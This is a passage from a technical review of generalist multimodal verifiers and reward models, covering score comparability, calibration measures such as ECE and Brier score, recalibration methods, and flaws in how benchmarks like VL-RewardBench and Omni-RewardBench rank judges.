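The loss therefore stays the same whatever *g* is. For example, *g* could add 3 points to every picture's score and subtract 3 from every caption's. The verifier would be just as accurate on any test that compares outputs for the same prompt, but a poor picture could now outscore an excellent caption. The loss in *You Only Judge Once* has the same limitation, because its candidates also share a prompt.

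Scores for one picture under two criteria aren't comparable either. If the red-coat picture scores 1.2 for "match the sentence" and 0.7 for "make the reader want to be there", this doesn't mean it does better on the first.

In practice, *g* is unlikely to be random. One network produces all the scores, so similar prompts probably get similar offsets. Scores for two beach scenes may therefore compare reasonably well, but scores for a beach scene and a caption are probably less comparable because the prompts have less in common. The loss does not correct the offsets in either case.

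The loss does give meaning to the size of a score difference, but that size reflects how much raters agree, not how much better one output is. If 95% of raters prefer a correct caption to one that mentions a dog that isn't there, the best-fitting difference is about 2.9. If only 70% prefer the light in one picture to the light in another, the difference is the 0.85 worked out earlier. The second difference is smaller because raters disagree more about the light, though the publisher may care about it just as much.

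A single Bradley-Terry score can't serve as a probability of being correct, either. Applying the function *σ* to it gives the probability of beating an imaginary output whose score is zero. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tried this with Skywork-Reward-V2, a text reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs. Its scores implied a 90% chance that an answer was correct where the true rate was 47%.

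Training on ratings of single outputs makes scores comparable across tasks only if the ratings share a common standard. UnifiedReward's training data, for instance, kept each dataset's own rating range. If the video raters were a point stricter than the picture raters, the model would learn to score clips a point lower than equally good pictures, because doing so would lower its loss. Converting every range to a scale from 0 to 1 would give the ratings the same range but leave the difference in strictness. Percentiles have a similar problem, because a clip that beats 80% of the training clips is comparable with a picture that beats 80% of the training pictures only if the two collections are equally good.

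Scores share a common scale only if the training data connects the tasks. Raters could compare outputs for different prompts, or answer the same question about every output, such as whether the publisher should print it.

Without such a connection, average scores by medium are hard to interpret. *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks* (2026) reports the average ratings that human annotators and Gemini 3 Pro gave to three models' answers. Audio and video tasks tended to score higher than text and image tasks, which the paper presents as a sign that current models may already be fairly good at understanding sound and events over time. But easier questions or more lenient ratings on the audio and video tasks would produce the same pattern.

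### Measuring calibration

The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts verdicts into *M* bins by confidence, for instance 80–90% and 90–100%, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that were right:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n} \left| \text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m \right|$$

Here *n* is the number of verdicts, *n*ₘ the number in bin *m*, accₘ the share of verdicts in that bin that were right, and confₘ their average confidence. Suppose a judge gives 60 verdicts with 90% confidence and gets 50 right, then gives 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 right. The first bin is off by 6.7 points and the second is exact, so the ECE is 0.6 × 6.7, or 4 points.

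The Brier score doesn't use bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score, but only the Brier score also measures how well a judge's confidence separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones. Agnihotri and Kapoor point out that a judge can reach an ECE of zero by always giving its average accuracy as its confidence. They therefore report ECE but don't use it to decide which method is better.

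ECE also depends on the choice of bins and tends to be too high on small samples. As a rough guide, suppose 200 verdicts fall evenly into ten bins and three-quarters are right. With 20 verdicts in each bin, the share that is right will typically vary by about 10 points through chance alone, so even a perfectly calibrated judge would show an ECE of about 8 points.

### How pooling hides errors

Suppose a judge states 75% confidence in every verdict. It is right on 90% of image items and 60% of video items, and the test has equal numbers of each.

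| Items | Stated confidence | Verdicts that were right | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 75% | 90% | 15 points | 0.1125 |
| Video | 75% | 60% | 15 points | 0.2625 |
| Both together | 75% | 75% | 0 points | 0.1875 |

The pooled calibration error is zero because the judge's underconfidence on images cancels its overconfidence on video. The miscalibration does raise the pooled Brier score, which would fall from 0.1875 to 0.165 if the judge stated 90% on images and 60% on video. But you can't tell from 0.1875 alone that the judge is miscalibrated, because a well-calibrated judge could get the same score on harder items.

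The pooled error also depends on the mix of items. If four-fifths of the items were video, overall accuracy would be 66%, and the pooled error would rise from zero to 9 points without any change in the judge. When the bins are the same, the pooled ECE is at most the average of the separate tasks' ECEs, weighted by the number of items, so pooling can only hide error. Reports on a generalist verifier should therefore give its calibration and the number of items for each task.

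### Calibration by medium

No one appears to have published calibration measurements broken down by medium for UnifiedReward, Omni-Reward or any other generalist verifier. The closest evidence comes from models that choose among given answers to a question, instead of judging another model's output. *UniJev* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2026; a different team from UnifiedReward's) tested such models on 764 text, 1,858 image and 502 video questions. The table gives ECE for some of the models that handle all three media.

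| Model | Text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-26B | 0.164 | 0.124 | 0.308 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.075 |
| OneJev | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.061 |
| Valen | 0.093 | 0.007 | 0.085 |
| UniJev (2B), before calibration training | 0.057 | 0.060 | 0.077 |
| UniJev (2B), after | 0.055 | 0.030 | 0.052 |
| UniJev (9B), before | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.077 |
| UniJev (9B), after | 0.048 | 0.031 | 0.063 |

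Good calibration in one medium doesn't guarantee it in another. Gemma4 averaged 97% confidence and 85% accuracy on images, but 94% confidence and 63% accuracy on video. Valen's calibration error was under one point on images and about nine on text and video. Some of the video error may be sampling noise, since there were only 502 video questions, but Gemma4's 31-point gap is too large for noise to explain.

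Before its calibration training, the smaller UniJev model was too cautious on many image answers and too confident on a few text answers. Across all questions, it looked slightly too cautious, with 75% average confidence and 79% accuracy. About half of its image answers had a confidence of 90–95%, and nearly all of those were right. Only 70% of its few text answers with confidence above 95% were right.

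UniJev's calibration training, called CORA, sets confidence targets from the model's own accuracy on labelled questions. At each step, the model answers 256 training questions, and the answers are sorted into ten bins by confidence. If 15 of the 20 answers in the 80–90% bin are right, training moves the confidence of all 20 towards 75%. The targets change as the model changes during training.

CORA halved the error on images for both model sizes and reduced it somewhat on video, while accuracy stayed almost the same. But each bin mixes text, images and video, so CORA can't directly correct errors that cancel within a bin. In the earlier example, every verdict would be in the same bin with a target of 75%, so CORA would change nothing. Text made up only 8% of the training records, which may explain why text calibration barely improved in the smaller model and worsened slightly in the larger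 one. A natural next step would be to test separate bins for each medium, since the paper's comparisons vary only the number of bins, the group size and similar settings.

### When differences in scale cancel out

Incomparable scores do little harm when the verifier only compares outputs for the same prompt. Best-of-*N* selection is one such case, and so is picking the best and worst outputs for DPO. GRPO goes further because it also divides by the group's standard deviation *s*. If a task multiplies every reward by a positive number *a* and adds an offset *b*, both disappear:

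$$\frac{(aR_k + b) - (a\mu + b)}{a s} = \frac{R_k - \mu}{s}$$

A policy model could therefore train on pictures scored from 1 to 5 and captions scored from 0 to 100 without the captions dominating. The cancellation isn't quite complete, because the small constant *ε* in the full formula doesn't scale with the rewards, and a distortion that stretches only part of the scale still affects the result. Rescaling also magnifies noise. Eight nearly identical captions with scores between 4.01 and 4.03 produce updates as large as those from eight captions of very different quality.

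Some versions of GRPO subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. The offset *b* still cancels, but a task whose scores vary twice as widely has twice the influence on training. Agnihotri and Kapoor used such a version to train Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics in separate runs, with a different judge as the reward in each. One judge's calibration error on the policy model's answers was about half the other's (0.074 versus 0.141). The resulting models scored 76.8% and 75.5% on MATH500, a difference within the margin of error. In 57% of the training groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so a better judge had little chance to help.

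### When they don't

A fixed threshold applies the same cutoff to every prompt, so score offsets between prompts directly affect which answers pass. Among answers that Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge rated above 0.9, 94% were correct on general knowledge, 91% on instruction following and 87% on mathematics, but only 76% on graduate-level science and 74% on code. The science figure is based on just 49 answers, but the code figure is based on 487. Even within text, then, the same threshold lets through far more errors in some domains than in others. Benchmarks that count two close scores as a tie also rely on a fixed threshold.

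Inconsistent scoring across tasks also skews data filtering. Suppose a developer trains an image and video generator on every output that scores at least 4, and the verifier scores images a point higher than videos of equal quality. The filtered data will contain too many images, including mediocre ones, and too few videos.

Confidence matters most when it is used to decide who makes the final judgment. A publisher might accept the judge's verdict when its confidence is above 70% and send all other items to an editor. Suppose the publisher has 1,000 pictures and 1,000 clips. If the judge always states 75%, the publisher accepts every verdict, including 100 wrong ones on pictures and 400 on clips. If the judge stated 90% on pictures and 60% on clips, the same rule would send every clip to an editor, leaving only the 100 errors on pictures.

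Rewards that add several scores also need a common scale, even with GRPO. Suppose the publisher trains a model to produce a picture and a caption together, with the sum of their scores as the reward. If picture scores within a group typically vary by 0.1 and caption scores by 1, the captions will almost entirely determine which outputs the training favours. GRPO divides the sum by its standard deviation, but this doesn't correct the imbalance because it rescales both scores equally.

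Developers usually set this balance by hand. In *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026) use a reward that combines correctness, a format term and two calibration terms weighted 0.2 and 0.3. They reduce the format term's weight from 1.0 to 0.3 during training so that it doesn't compete with the calibration terms. Developers would need to adjust such weights if the range of one of the scores changed. Rescaling each score within the group before adding them would avoid this, but it would also give full weight to a score whose differences are mostly noise.

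### Recalibrating with a few labels

The simplest remedy leaves the judge as it is and corrects its stated probabilities. Platt scaling does this with two numbers, *a* and *b*, fitted to labelled examples:

$$p' = \sigma\left(a \log \frac{p}{1 - p} + b\right)$$

If *a* is 1, an offset *b* of +1.10 on images would raise the confidence of the judge whose confidence is always 75% to 90%, and an offset of −0.69 on video would lower it to 60%. No single pair of values for *a* and *b* can do both, because the judge starts from 75% on both tasks. A generalist therefore needs a separate correction for each task on which its errors differ.

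*Calibrated Decision Rewards* tests how well one correction works across tasks, though only on text. Its judge is a 26-billion-parameter model that reads a problem and an answer and returns the probability that the answer is correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor average this probability over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect" to remove any preference for the first option. They then fit *a* and *b* to 1,024 labelled mathematics answers from other models, which lowers a stated 80% to about 71%. For comparison, they did the same with an ordinary judge, which is built on the same base model but answers with the letter of an option. The table shows each judge's ECE in other domains, using the correction fitted to its mathematics scores.

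| Domain | Decision model: uncorrected | Corrected on mathematics | Corrected on 100 of the domain's own labels | Ordinary judge: uncorrected | Corrected on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.096 | 0.074 | not given | 0.094 | 0.115 |
| Instruction following | 0.086 | 0.075 | not given | 0.199 | 0.300 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.075 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
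| Code | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.090 | 0.211 | 0.233 |

In every domain, the correction fitted to mathematics helped the decision model but hurt the ordinary judge. A correction fitted to one task may therefore help or hurt on another, and a developer can't know in advance which will happen. On code, 100 code labels helped much more than 1,024 mathematics labels.

Training with the decision model as the reward raised the policy model's accuracy on MATH500 from 72.2% to 76.8%. Rewards based on the correct answers raised it to 76.9%, and random rewards to only 72.8%. But the decision model's scores were less well calibrated when the team trained only on problems the policy model usually failed. The average reward was 0.28, although only 17% of the answers were right. Both authors work for the company that built the decision model, and the training results come from single runs on mathematics with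 one small policy model.

### Reading confidence from inside the judge

A judge's internal activations may indicate its reliability better than the confidence it states. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of these activations, to predict whether the judge's verdict was right, using the Brier score as the training loss. They compared the probe with asking the judge for its confidence and with measuring how often ten separate attempts agreed, but tested it only on text.

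With Llama 70B as judge, the probe had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.025 on correctness tasks when the test questions came from the same collection as the training data. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.131, and agreement between attempts had one of about 0.20. The probe also did better than stated confidence on JudgeBench, a difficult test it hadn't trained on (0.077 against 0.145), but worse on the easier RewardBench (0.067 against 0.045). For one smaller judge, the gap on RewardBench was much larger, with an ECE of 0.190 for the probe and 0.007 for stated confidence.

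Radharapu and colleagues explain that the probe is cautious, while the judge's stated confidence is generally too high and so happens to fit a test on which the judge is nearly always right. They argue that caution is useful where errors have serious consequences. That is fair, but a verifier that is too cautious on easy tasks also sends editors many items that don't need checking. If switching between two text benchmarks changes the result this much, we can't assume that a probe trained on captions will work on video clips. The method also needs the judge's activations, which closed models don't provide.

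### Methods tested on images

The wording of a question affects a judge's answer, and the best wording may differ between a photograph and a fantasy painting. Slyman, Tanjim and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles*, used this to calibrate GPT-4o as a judge of generated images. They asked it to compare each pair of images using several wordings of the same question, and combined the resulting probabilities. The weights depend on what the images look like:

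$$p(v \mid x) \approx \sum_z p(z \mid x) \sum_q w_{z,q}\, p(v \mid x, q)$$

Here *x* is the item, *v* the verdict and *q* a wording. An algorithm first sorts images into groups *z* by visual similarity. Each group has its own weights *w*, and an image that resembles several groups gets a blend of their weights. The team fitted the weights to 5 to 50 labelled pairs, with a term that discourages relying too readily on a single wording.

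These are the results on HPSv2, a collection of human choices between generated images, with ten wordings and 20 labelled pairs:

| Method | ECE | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wording, chosen at random | 0.260 | 0.271 | 66.7% |
| All wordings, equal weights | 0.142 | 0.151 | 80.4% |
| Learned weights, same for all images | 0.114 | 0.147 | 81.0% |
| Learned weights for each image group | 0.091 | 0.135 | 82.0% |

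Using several wordings brought most of the improvement, and adapting the weights to the image brought a smaller part. ECE was nearly the same with 4 groups as with 64. The drawback is that each verdict takes ten calls to GPT-4o.

The team also tested pairs of images that showed different kinds of people but fitted the same caption, on the assumption that an unbiased judge should be 50% confident. The method's confidence averaged about 70%, compared with 66% for equal weights and 84% for a single wording. Some of the images may have been better than others, so 50% is a strict target. Slyman and colleagues expect the method to work for questions about images too, but they tested it only on text-to-image generation. Grouping items by task as well as by appearance would be one way to adapt it to a generalist verifier.

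A judge can also give a range instead of a single score. Kumar and colleagues used conformal prediction, which takes labelled examples and calculates how wide the range must be to contain the human score 90% of the time. The guarantee holds only if new items resemble the labelled ones. With LLaVA-Critic as the judge, the average range on the scale from 1 to 5 was 3.05 points wide, out of a possible 4. It was 2.08 points for questions about aesthetics and 3.50 for infographics, so a score for an infographic says very little by itself. (The abstract gives these widths as about 40% and 70% of the scale, apparently dividing by five. Dividing by the four points between 1 and 5 gives 52% and 88%.)

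A weak judge can still have a narrow range. On MM-Vet, a set of general questions about images, the range was 2.18 points wide, but the judge's scores correlated with human scores at only 0.26. This can happen when human scores vary little on a task, because even a weak judge will then seldom be far off.

Ranges can have the same pooling problem as confidence. Ranges that contain the human score 90% of the time overall may contain it more than 90% of the time on easy tasks and less than 90% on hard ones. Kumar and colleagues therefore sorted their 14 datasets into easy, medium and hard groups and calculated the ranges separately for each group. They report narrower ranges on the easy tasks and better coverage on the hard ones.

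### Training confidence by comparison, and combining judges

Cui and colleagues trained vision-language models to state their confidence in their own answers more accurately. The models learned to be more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one to the same question, and less confident when the image was corrupted. The paper reports that this training improved calibration, but both rules compare confidence only within one question. Adding the same amount to every confidence for that question would satisfy the rules equally well, as long as the values stayed between 0 and 1. Like the Bradley-Terry loss, the rules therefore don't by themselves put confidence on a common scale across tasks.

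A developer with several judges could combine them instead of choosing one. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, compared panels of all available text judges with panels of only the most accurate ones. After calibration on labelled examples, the full panels usually gave better probabilities. On RewardBench 2, the full panel of 174 reward models had an average log loss of 0.006, against 0.013 for the best five. Both correspond to a probability of roughly 99% for the right answer, so the practical difference on that test is small.

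Weak judges can help because their errors may be predictable. If judges make independent errors, one that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, since calibration can reverse the weaker judge's verdicts. For a generalist verifier, though, this would have to be done separately for each task. A judge that is usually wrong about clips may usually be right about captions, so giving it a single weight for both would lose useful information.

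## How generalist verifiers are tested

The argument for one verifier also relies on being able to test how reliable it is. A publisher choosing a verifier would probably compare average accuracy on a few public benchmarks. These averages depend on which tasks are included, how the benchmark scores ties, and whether the verifier was trained on similar examples. Changing any of these can reverse the ranking of two models.

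### The main tests

In VL-RewardBench, the judge is given an image, a question and two answers, and picks the better answer. The pairs cover general questions, hallucination (answers with invented content) and reasoning. Multimodal RewardBench uses the same format but also covers areas such as knowledge, coding and safety. Both test only understanding tasks. Multimodal RewardBench 2 adds pairs of generated and edited images. Bai and colleagues used these pairs to test their Thinking Reward Model.

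Omni-RewardBench covers nine tasks, and every item has a written criterion. Jin and colleagues collected prompts and outputs, and three doctoral students, all co-authors, wrote the criteria and labelled the pairs. The team discarded 23% of the items because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the annotators disagreed. Agreement measured by Krippendorff's alpha was 0.701, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dropping the disputed items makes the labels more trustworthy but leaves the test with fewer close calls than a publisher would face.

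The benchmark may also contain less independent evidence than its size suggests. Pairs of generated images have 7.6 criteria on average. If the benchmark counts every criterion as a separate item, its 509 items for generated images come from only about 67 pairs. A judge that misreads one image could then get several items wrong.

ViVerBench consists of true/false questions about images, and the correct answer is "true" for half of them. Zhang and colleagues had 12 experts write the items for five of its 16 tasks by introducing errors into matching image-prompt pairs. Programs generated the items for four tasks, including mazes, and the other seven use adapted public datasets. Five more experts reviewed the items. Ten people then took the test in two groups, so that nobody saw both the true and the false version of the same item. Their accuracy averaged 93.2%, but human accuracy is not an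 upper limit on every task. On LaTeX formulas, people scored only 70.6%, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 92.2%.

*You Only Judge Once* introduces two tests with four candidates per question. For MR²Bench-Image, annotators ranked eight models' answers to each of 240 questions. MR²Bench-Video uses about 94,000 comparisons by 1,116 crowdworkers. Their judgments sometimes contradicted each other, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. To get consistent rankings, the team combined the comparisons into a network of 57,998 preferences and removed 22% of those preferences.

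| Test | The judge's task | Items | Source of the labels | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | pick the better of two answers about an image | 1,250 | GPT and people | 50% |
| Multimodal RewardBench | the same | 5,211 | people | 50% |
| Omni-RewardBench | pick the better of two outputs under a criterion | 3,725 | three of its authors | 50%, or 33% with ties |
| ViVerBench | say whether an image is right | 3,594 | experts, programs, public datasets | 50% |
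| MR²Bench-Image | pick the best of four answers about an image | 240 | people | 25% |
| MR²Bench-Video | pick the best of four answers about a video | 495 | crowdworkers | 25% |

### No single ranking of judges

The next table gives results from *You Only Judge Once* (April 2026), which tested general models from 2025. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores are mainly useful for comparing the tests. The last row is the paper's own verifier, which scores all candidates together.

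| Judge | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MR²Bench-Image | MR²Bench-Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.0 | 64.6 | 87.1 | 50.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.6 | 78.2 | 72.9 | 49.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 82.4 | 71.2 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 67.1 | 79.0 | 60.8 | 49.9 |
| Joint verifier (Molmo2-4B) | 82.2 | 73.2 | 62.5 | 50.7 |

GPT-5 is the best general model on VL-RewardBench and the worst of the four on Multimodal RewardBench, although both tests use pairs of answers about images. On Multimodal RewardBench, it scores below the 71.5% that Jin and colleagues list for GPT-4o, a much older model. GPT-5 is unlikely to be a worse judge than GPT-4o overall, so part of this gap probably comes from differences in how the two teams ran the test.

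GPT-5's 14-point lead on MR²Bench-Image also calls for some caution, because the eight models whose answers the annotators ranked include GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini. If the annotators usually ranked GPT-5's answer first, GPT-5 could score well as a judge by favouring its own style. Rerunning the test without GPT-5's answers would show how much of the lead remains.

### Seven tasks or nine

Jin and colleagues average each model's accuracy over the tasks it supports. Omni-RewardBench has nine tasks, but two involve audio, which many models can't process, so those models are averaged over the other seven. The general models mostly do badly on generated audio, so supporting it tends to lower their average.

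Recalculating the averages on the seven shared tasks changes the order:

| Judge | Published average, with ties | Tasks averaged | Seven shared tasks, with ties | Seven shared tasks, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.54 | 7 | 66.54 | 76.66 |
| Omni-Reward (discriminative) | 65.36 | 9 | 64.81 | 74.47 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 65.12 | 7 | 65.12 | 75.27 |
| GPT-4o | 64.62 | 9 | 67.76 | 76.28 |
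| GPT-4o-mini | 64.00 | 7 | 64.00 | 74.42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.79 | 9 | 64.76 | 74.91 |

In the published averages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads GPT-4o by 1.9 points. On the seven tasks that both models judged, GPT-4o leads by 1.2 points when ties count, and Claude leads by 0.4 when they don't. Each seven-task average with ties has a sampling error of about 0.9 points, or more if items share the same outputs. The shared tasks therefore don't show which model is the better judge, although the published averages make GPT-4o look clearly worse. GPT-4o's nine-task average also combines two models, because the team used a separate audio version for the two audio tasks.

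Audio has the opposite effect on Omni-Reward, which is unusually good at it. Without the two audio tasks, it falls slightly behind Gemma-3 27B.

The published average skips the audio task, which is wrong for a publisher that needs to check audio, because a model that can't judge audio is no use for that job. A fair comparison would give one average for the shared tasks and list results on the remaining tasks separately.

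Multimodal RewardBench has a similar problem. Jin and colleagues report that Omni-Reward, with 70.5%, matches Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 72.0%. But they give no toxicity score for Omni-Reward, and toxicity was Claude's weakest category, at 60.6%. Across the seven categories with scores for both models, the simple average is 68.6% for Omni-Reward and 71.5% for Claude. Omni-Reward's scores range from 48.5% on coding, which is no better than guessing, to 85.1% on visual question answering.

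### What ties do to the scores

About 12% of the pairs in Omni-RewardBench (441 of 3,725) are ties, in which neither output is better under the criterion. The paper reports accuracy both with these pairs, when the judge can choose either output or declare a tie, and without them, when it must choose one output.

A generative judge writes "tie" when it rates two outputs as equal. A discriminative verifier only gives each output a score, so the evaluator has to set a threshold for how close two scores must be to count as a tie. If the publisher's two pictures score 1.2 and 0.9, a threshold of 0.5 makes them a tie and a threshold of 0.2 makes the first one the winner. Jin and colleagues tried different thresholds and reported the highest accuracy. They therefore used the test's own labels to choose the threshold, whereas a generative judge decides ties without those labels.

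The best threshold barely raised Omni-Reward's reported average, which was 65.4% and would have been 65.2% if the model had never declared a tie. On five of the nine tasks, the two figures are identical. Its score with ties therefore barely measures whether it can recognize outputs of equal quality.

The larger benefit is avoiding false ties. The audio version of GPT-4o picked the better of two generated sounds in 211 of the 396 pairs that had a winner. Those correct choices alone make up 51.3% of all 411 pairs. When the model was allowed to declare ties, its accuracy on the full set was only 44.5%, so it must have declared ties in many pairs that had a winner. A discriminative verifier that made the same mistake could have avoided the loss with a threshold of zero.

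False ties also make Omni-Reward's training look more effective. Its starting model, MiniCPM-o-2.6, averaged 46.7% on the test with ties, and Omni-Reward averaged 65.4%, a gain of 18.7 points. On the test without ties, the gain is 11.5 points. If MiniCPM-o-2.6 had always chosen a winner, as it did in the test without ties, it would have scored about 55.0% on the full set. About 8 of the 18.7 points therefore come from no longer declaring false ties. A simple change to the instructions might also have achieved this.

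Ties matter when a verifier labels training pairs for DPO, because picking a winner between two equally good outputs adds noise. A publisher choosing between two equally good pictures loses nothing if the verifier picks either. A useful test would report how many of the real ties the verifier finds and how many of its declared ties are real.

### A high score on hallucination

On the hallucination pairs of VL-RewardBench, where the verifier must find the answer with invented content, Omni-Reward's discriminative verifier scores 94.2% and GPT-4o scores 67.6%. On the reasoning pairs, Omni-Reward's verifier scores 60.4%, about 10 points below GPT-4o's 70.5% and only 3.3 points above LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the weak judge that UnifiedReward started from.

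This doesn't show in the overall score because most of the test consists of hallucination pairs. The general models' results imply that these make up nearly 60% of the pairs, and reasoning about a quarter. This weighting can change how verifiers rank. Skywork-VL-Reward leads IXC-2.5-Reward by 73.1% to 65.8% when every pair counts equally, but trails it by 69.0% to 70.0% when every group counts equally. Studies differ in which average they report, so readers have to check before comparing scores across papers.

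With these weights, Omni-Reward's three group scores should give it about 83% overall, but the paper reports 76.3%. One of the figures is probably wrong. The simple average of the three groups, 78.7%, does match.

A verifier may also reach a high hallucination score without checking the image carefully. LLaVA-OneVision-7B got only 20.1% of these pairs right. If every error was a choice of the worse answer, reversing the model's choices would give about 80%, higher than any of the 14 general models in the same table. The features that led this weak judge to choose an answer were therefore often signs that the answer was wrong. For instance, invented detail may make an answer sound more complete. A verifier can gain many points by learning to score such answers lower.

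Omni-Reward could have learned this from its training data. About 99,000 of its 317,000 training pairs come from RLAIF-V, which targets invented content, and another 12,000 come from VLFeedback. If VL-RewardBench took some of its pairs from the same collections, part of the 94.2% would reflect familiarity with their images, prompts or typical errors. Only comparing the items themselves could show whether they overlap.

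The verifier in *You Only Judge Once* was also trained on RLAIF-V and VLFeedback, along with two other collections of image preferences, POVID and WildVision. Training on all 436,000 examples instead of a subset of 73,000 raised its accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 62.1% to 82.2%, while its accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench went from 73.8% to 73.2%. A general improvement in judgment should have raised both. The difference could come from sources shared by the training data and VL-RewardBench, or from a large gain in the particular skill that VL-RewardBench emphasizes. The version trained from Qwen3-VL-4B scores only 63.3% on VL-RewardBench, but it is unclear whether it was trained on the full data.

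A verifier can score higher on a benchmark from its own project even when no test item appears in its training data. MM-RLHF-Reward is a verifier from the same project as the 170-pair MM-RLHF benchmark. It scores 85.0% on that benchmark, but 67.1% on Multimodal RewardBench and 51.0% on VL-RewardBench, so a reader who saw only the first result would badly overestimate it.

Drawing training and test data from the same source doesn't guarantee a high score, however. HPDv2 supplied 59,000 of Omni-Reward's training pairs and some of the material for Omni-RewardBench, yet Omni-Reward scored slightly lower than GPT-4o on generated images (67.1% versus 69.6% without ties). The benchmark's criteria were new, so training on HPDv2 images may have helped little.

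### Right verdicts for the right reasons

OmniVerifier-7B's gain over its starting model on ViVerBench falls from 8.3 points to 3.6 under the benchmark's stricter measure, which also checks the explanation behind each correct "false" verdict.

| Tasks | Gain in correct verdicts | Gain when the explanation must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, attributes, positions and other relations (4 tasks) | 13.5 points | 14.7 points |
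| All others (12 tasks) | 6.5 points | −0.1 points |

OmniVerifier improved by both measures on the tasks closest to its training data, shown in the first row. On the other 12 tasks, it gave more correct verdicts, but the number with sound explanations did not rise. The 20-point fall on block-stacking, mentioned earlier, lowers this second average considerably. Without that task, the average gain on the others would be 1.7 points. Even so, the overall gain of 8.3 points greatly overstates how well the training generalized.

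The stricter measure can also mislead, because a judge that always answers "true" scores 50%. It gets every true item right and never has to explain anything. Zhang and colleagues put random guessing at 25%, because a guesser gets half of the true items right and has almost no chance of explaining the false ones. OmniVerifier-7B's 55.9% and GPT-4o's 57.8% are well above that baseline, but only a little better than approving every picture. Reporting accuracy on true and false items separately would make this visible.

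Among the models tested in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest plain accuracy, at 74.5%, and Seed 1.5-VL was best under the stricter measure, at 69.3%. Models trailed people most on tasks with explicit rules. GPT-5 scored 50.7% on mazes and 58.9% on block-stacking, while people were almost perfect on both.

Newer small models seem to need less training as verifiers to match OmniVerifier-7B. In the OmniVerifier-M1 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B matched it before any such training.

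### How the judge gives its answer

A judge's accuracy also depends on whether it compares two outputs directly or scores each one separately. Jin and colleagues tested six general models both ways. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy, averaged over the tests with and without ties, was 71.6% for direct comparison and 53.3% for separate scores. Gemma-3-4B's fell from 66.6% to 37.6%. One likely reason is that a model scoring on a coarse scale often gives both outputs the same score. A publisher that wants a score for each picture therefore can't rely on accuracy measured by direct comparison.

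Accuracy on pairs can also overstate how well a verifier selects the best answer. On the same videos, the joint verifier from *You Only Judge Once* orders 77.4% of pairs correctly but picks the best of four answers only 50.7% of the time. The best answer has to beat three others, and if each comparison were independent with a 77.4% chance of success, it would win all three 0.774³, or 46%, of the time. With more candidates, as in typical best-of-*N* selection, the verifier would find the best one less often. Because this test counts picking the second-best answer as a failure, even a failed pick may be good, so a selection test should also report how much worse the chosen output is than the best one.

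Some judges do much better with one procedure than with another. R1-Reward, a verifier that writes its reasoning, chose the best of four answers about an image 58.8% of the time when it compared them two at a time, but 40.0% of the time when it was given all four at once. Qwen3-VL-32B improved from 60.8% to 67.5% when given all four at once, and GPT-5 hardly changed. A single standard procedure can therefore put some judges at a disadvantage.

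### Why correlated scores don't show a shared skill

Jin and colleagues found that models' scores on related Omni-RewardBench tasks were highly correlated, at 0.8 to 0.9 among understanding tasks and mostly 0.7 to 0.8 among generation tasks. If these correlations reflected a shared skill, a test could cover fewer tasks.

The correlations suggest that if a new general model judges answers about images well, it will probably judge answers about video well too. But general ability could explain most of the link, as a short calculation shows.

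Suppose general ability *G* affects two tasks, *A* and *B*, and each task's accuracy has a correlation of 0.9 with it. The correlation that remains between the tasks among models of equal ability is

$$r_{AB \cdot G} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{AG}\, r_{BG}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{AG}^2)(1 - r_{BG}^2)}}$$

If the raw correlation *r*<sub>AB</sub> is 0.85, the result is (0.85 − 0.81)/0.19, or about 0.21, so general ability would explain most of the apparent link between the tasks. If the raw correlation were 0.81, the result would be zero. The value of 0.9 is an assumption, but the example shows that correlations as high as those in Omni-RewardBench are compatible with almost no skill specific to the two tasks.

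Ties could also raise the correlations, because a model that declares too many of them will lose accuracy on several tasks at once, even if its errors have nothing else in common. Calculating the correlations only from pairs with a clear winner would remove this effect.

Correlations across finished models can suggest which training experiments to run, but they can't replace them.

Rankings also agree less between benchmarks than between tasks in the same benchmark. For ten models, Jin and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.46 between Omni-RewardBench and VL-RewardBench. They take this to mean that Omni-RewardBench measures something new. With so few models, though, chance could produce a correlation this high even if the two rankings were unrelated. A publisher can't assume that the best judge on one of these benchmarks will rank near the top on the other.

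### What an adequate test would report

An adequate report would start with the accuracy for each task and the number of items and distinct outputs used to measure it. An average is useful only if every model was tested on the same tasks, and the report should say whether it weights items or tasks equally. The publisher could then apply its own weights to the task accuracies. If it publishes ten pictures for every clip, a verifier's errors on pictures matter more to it than the average reflects.

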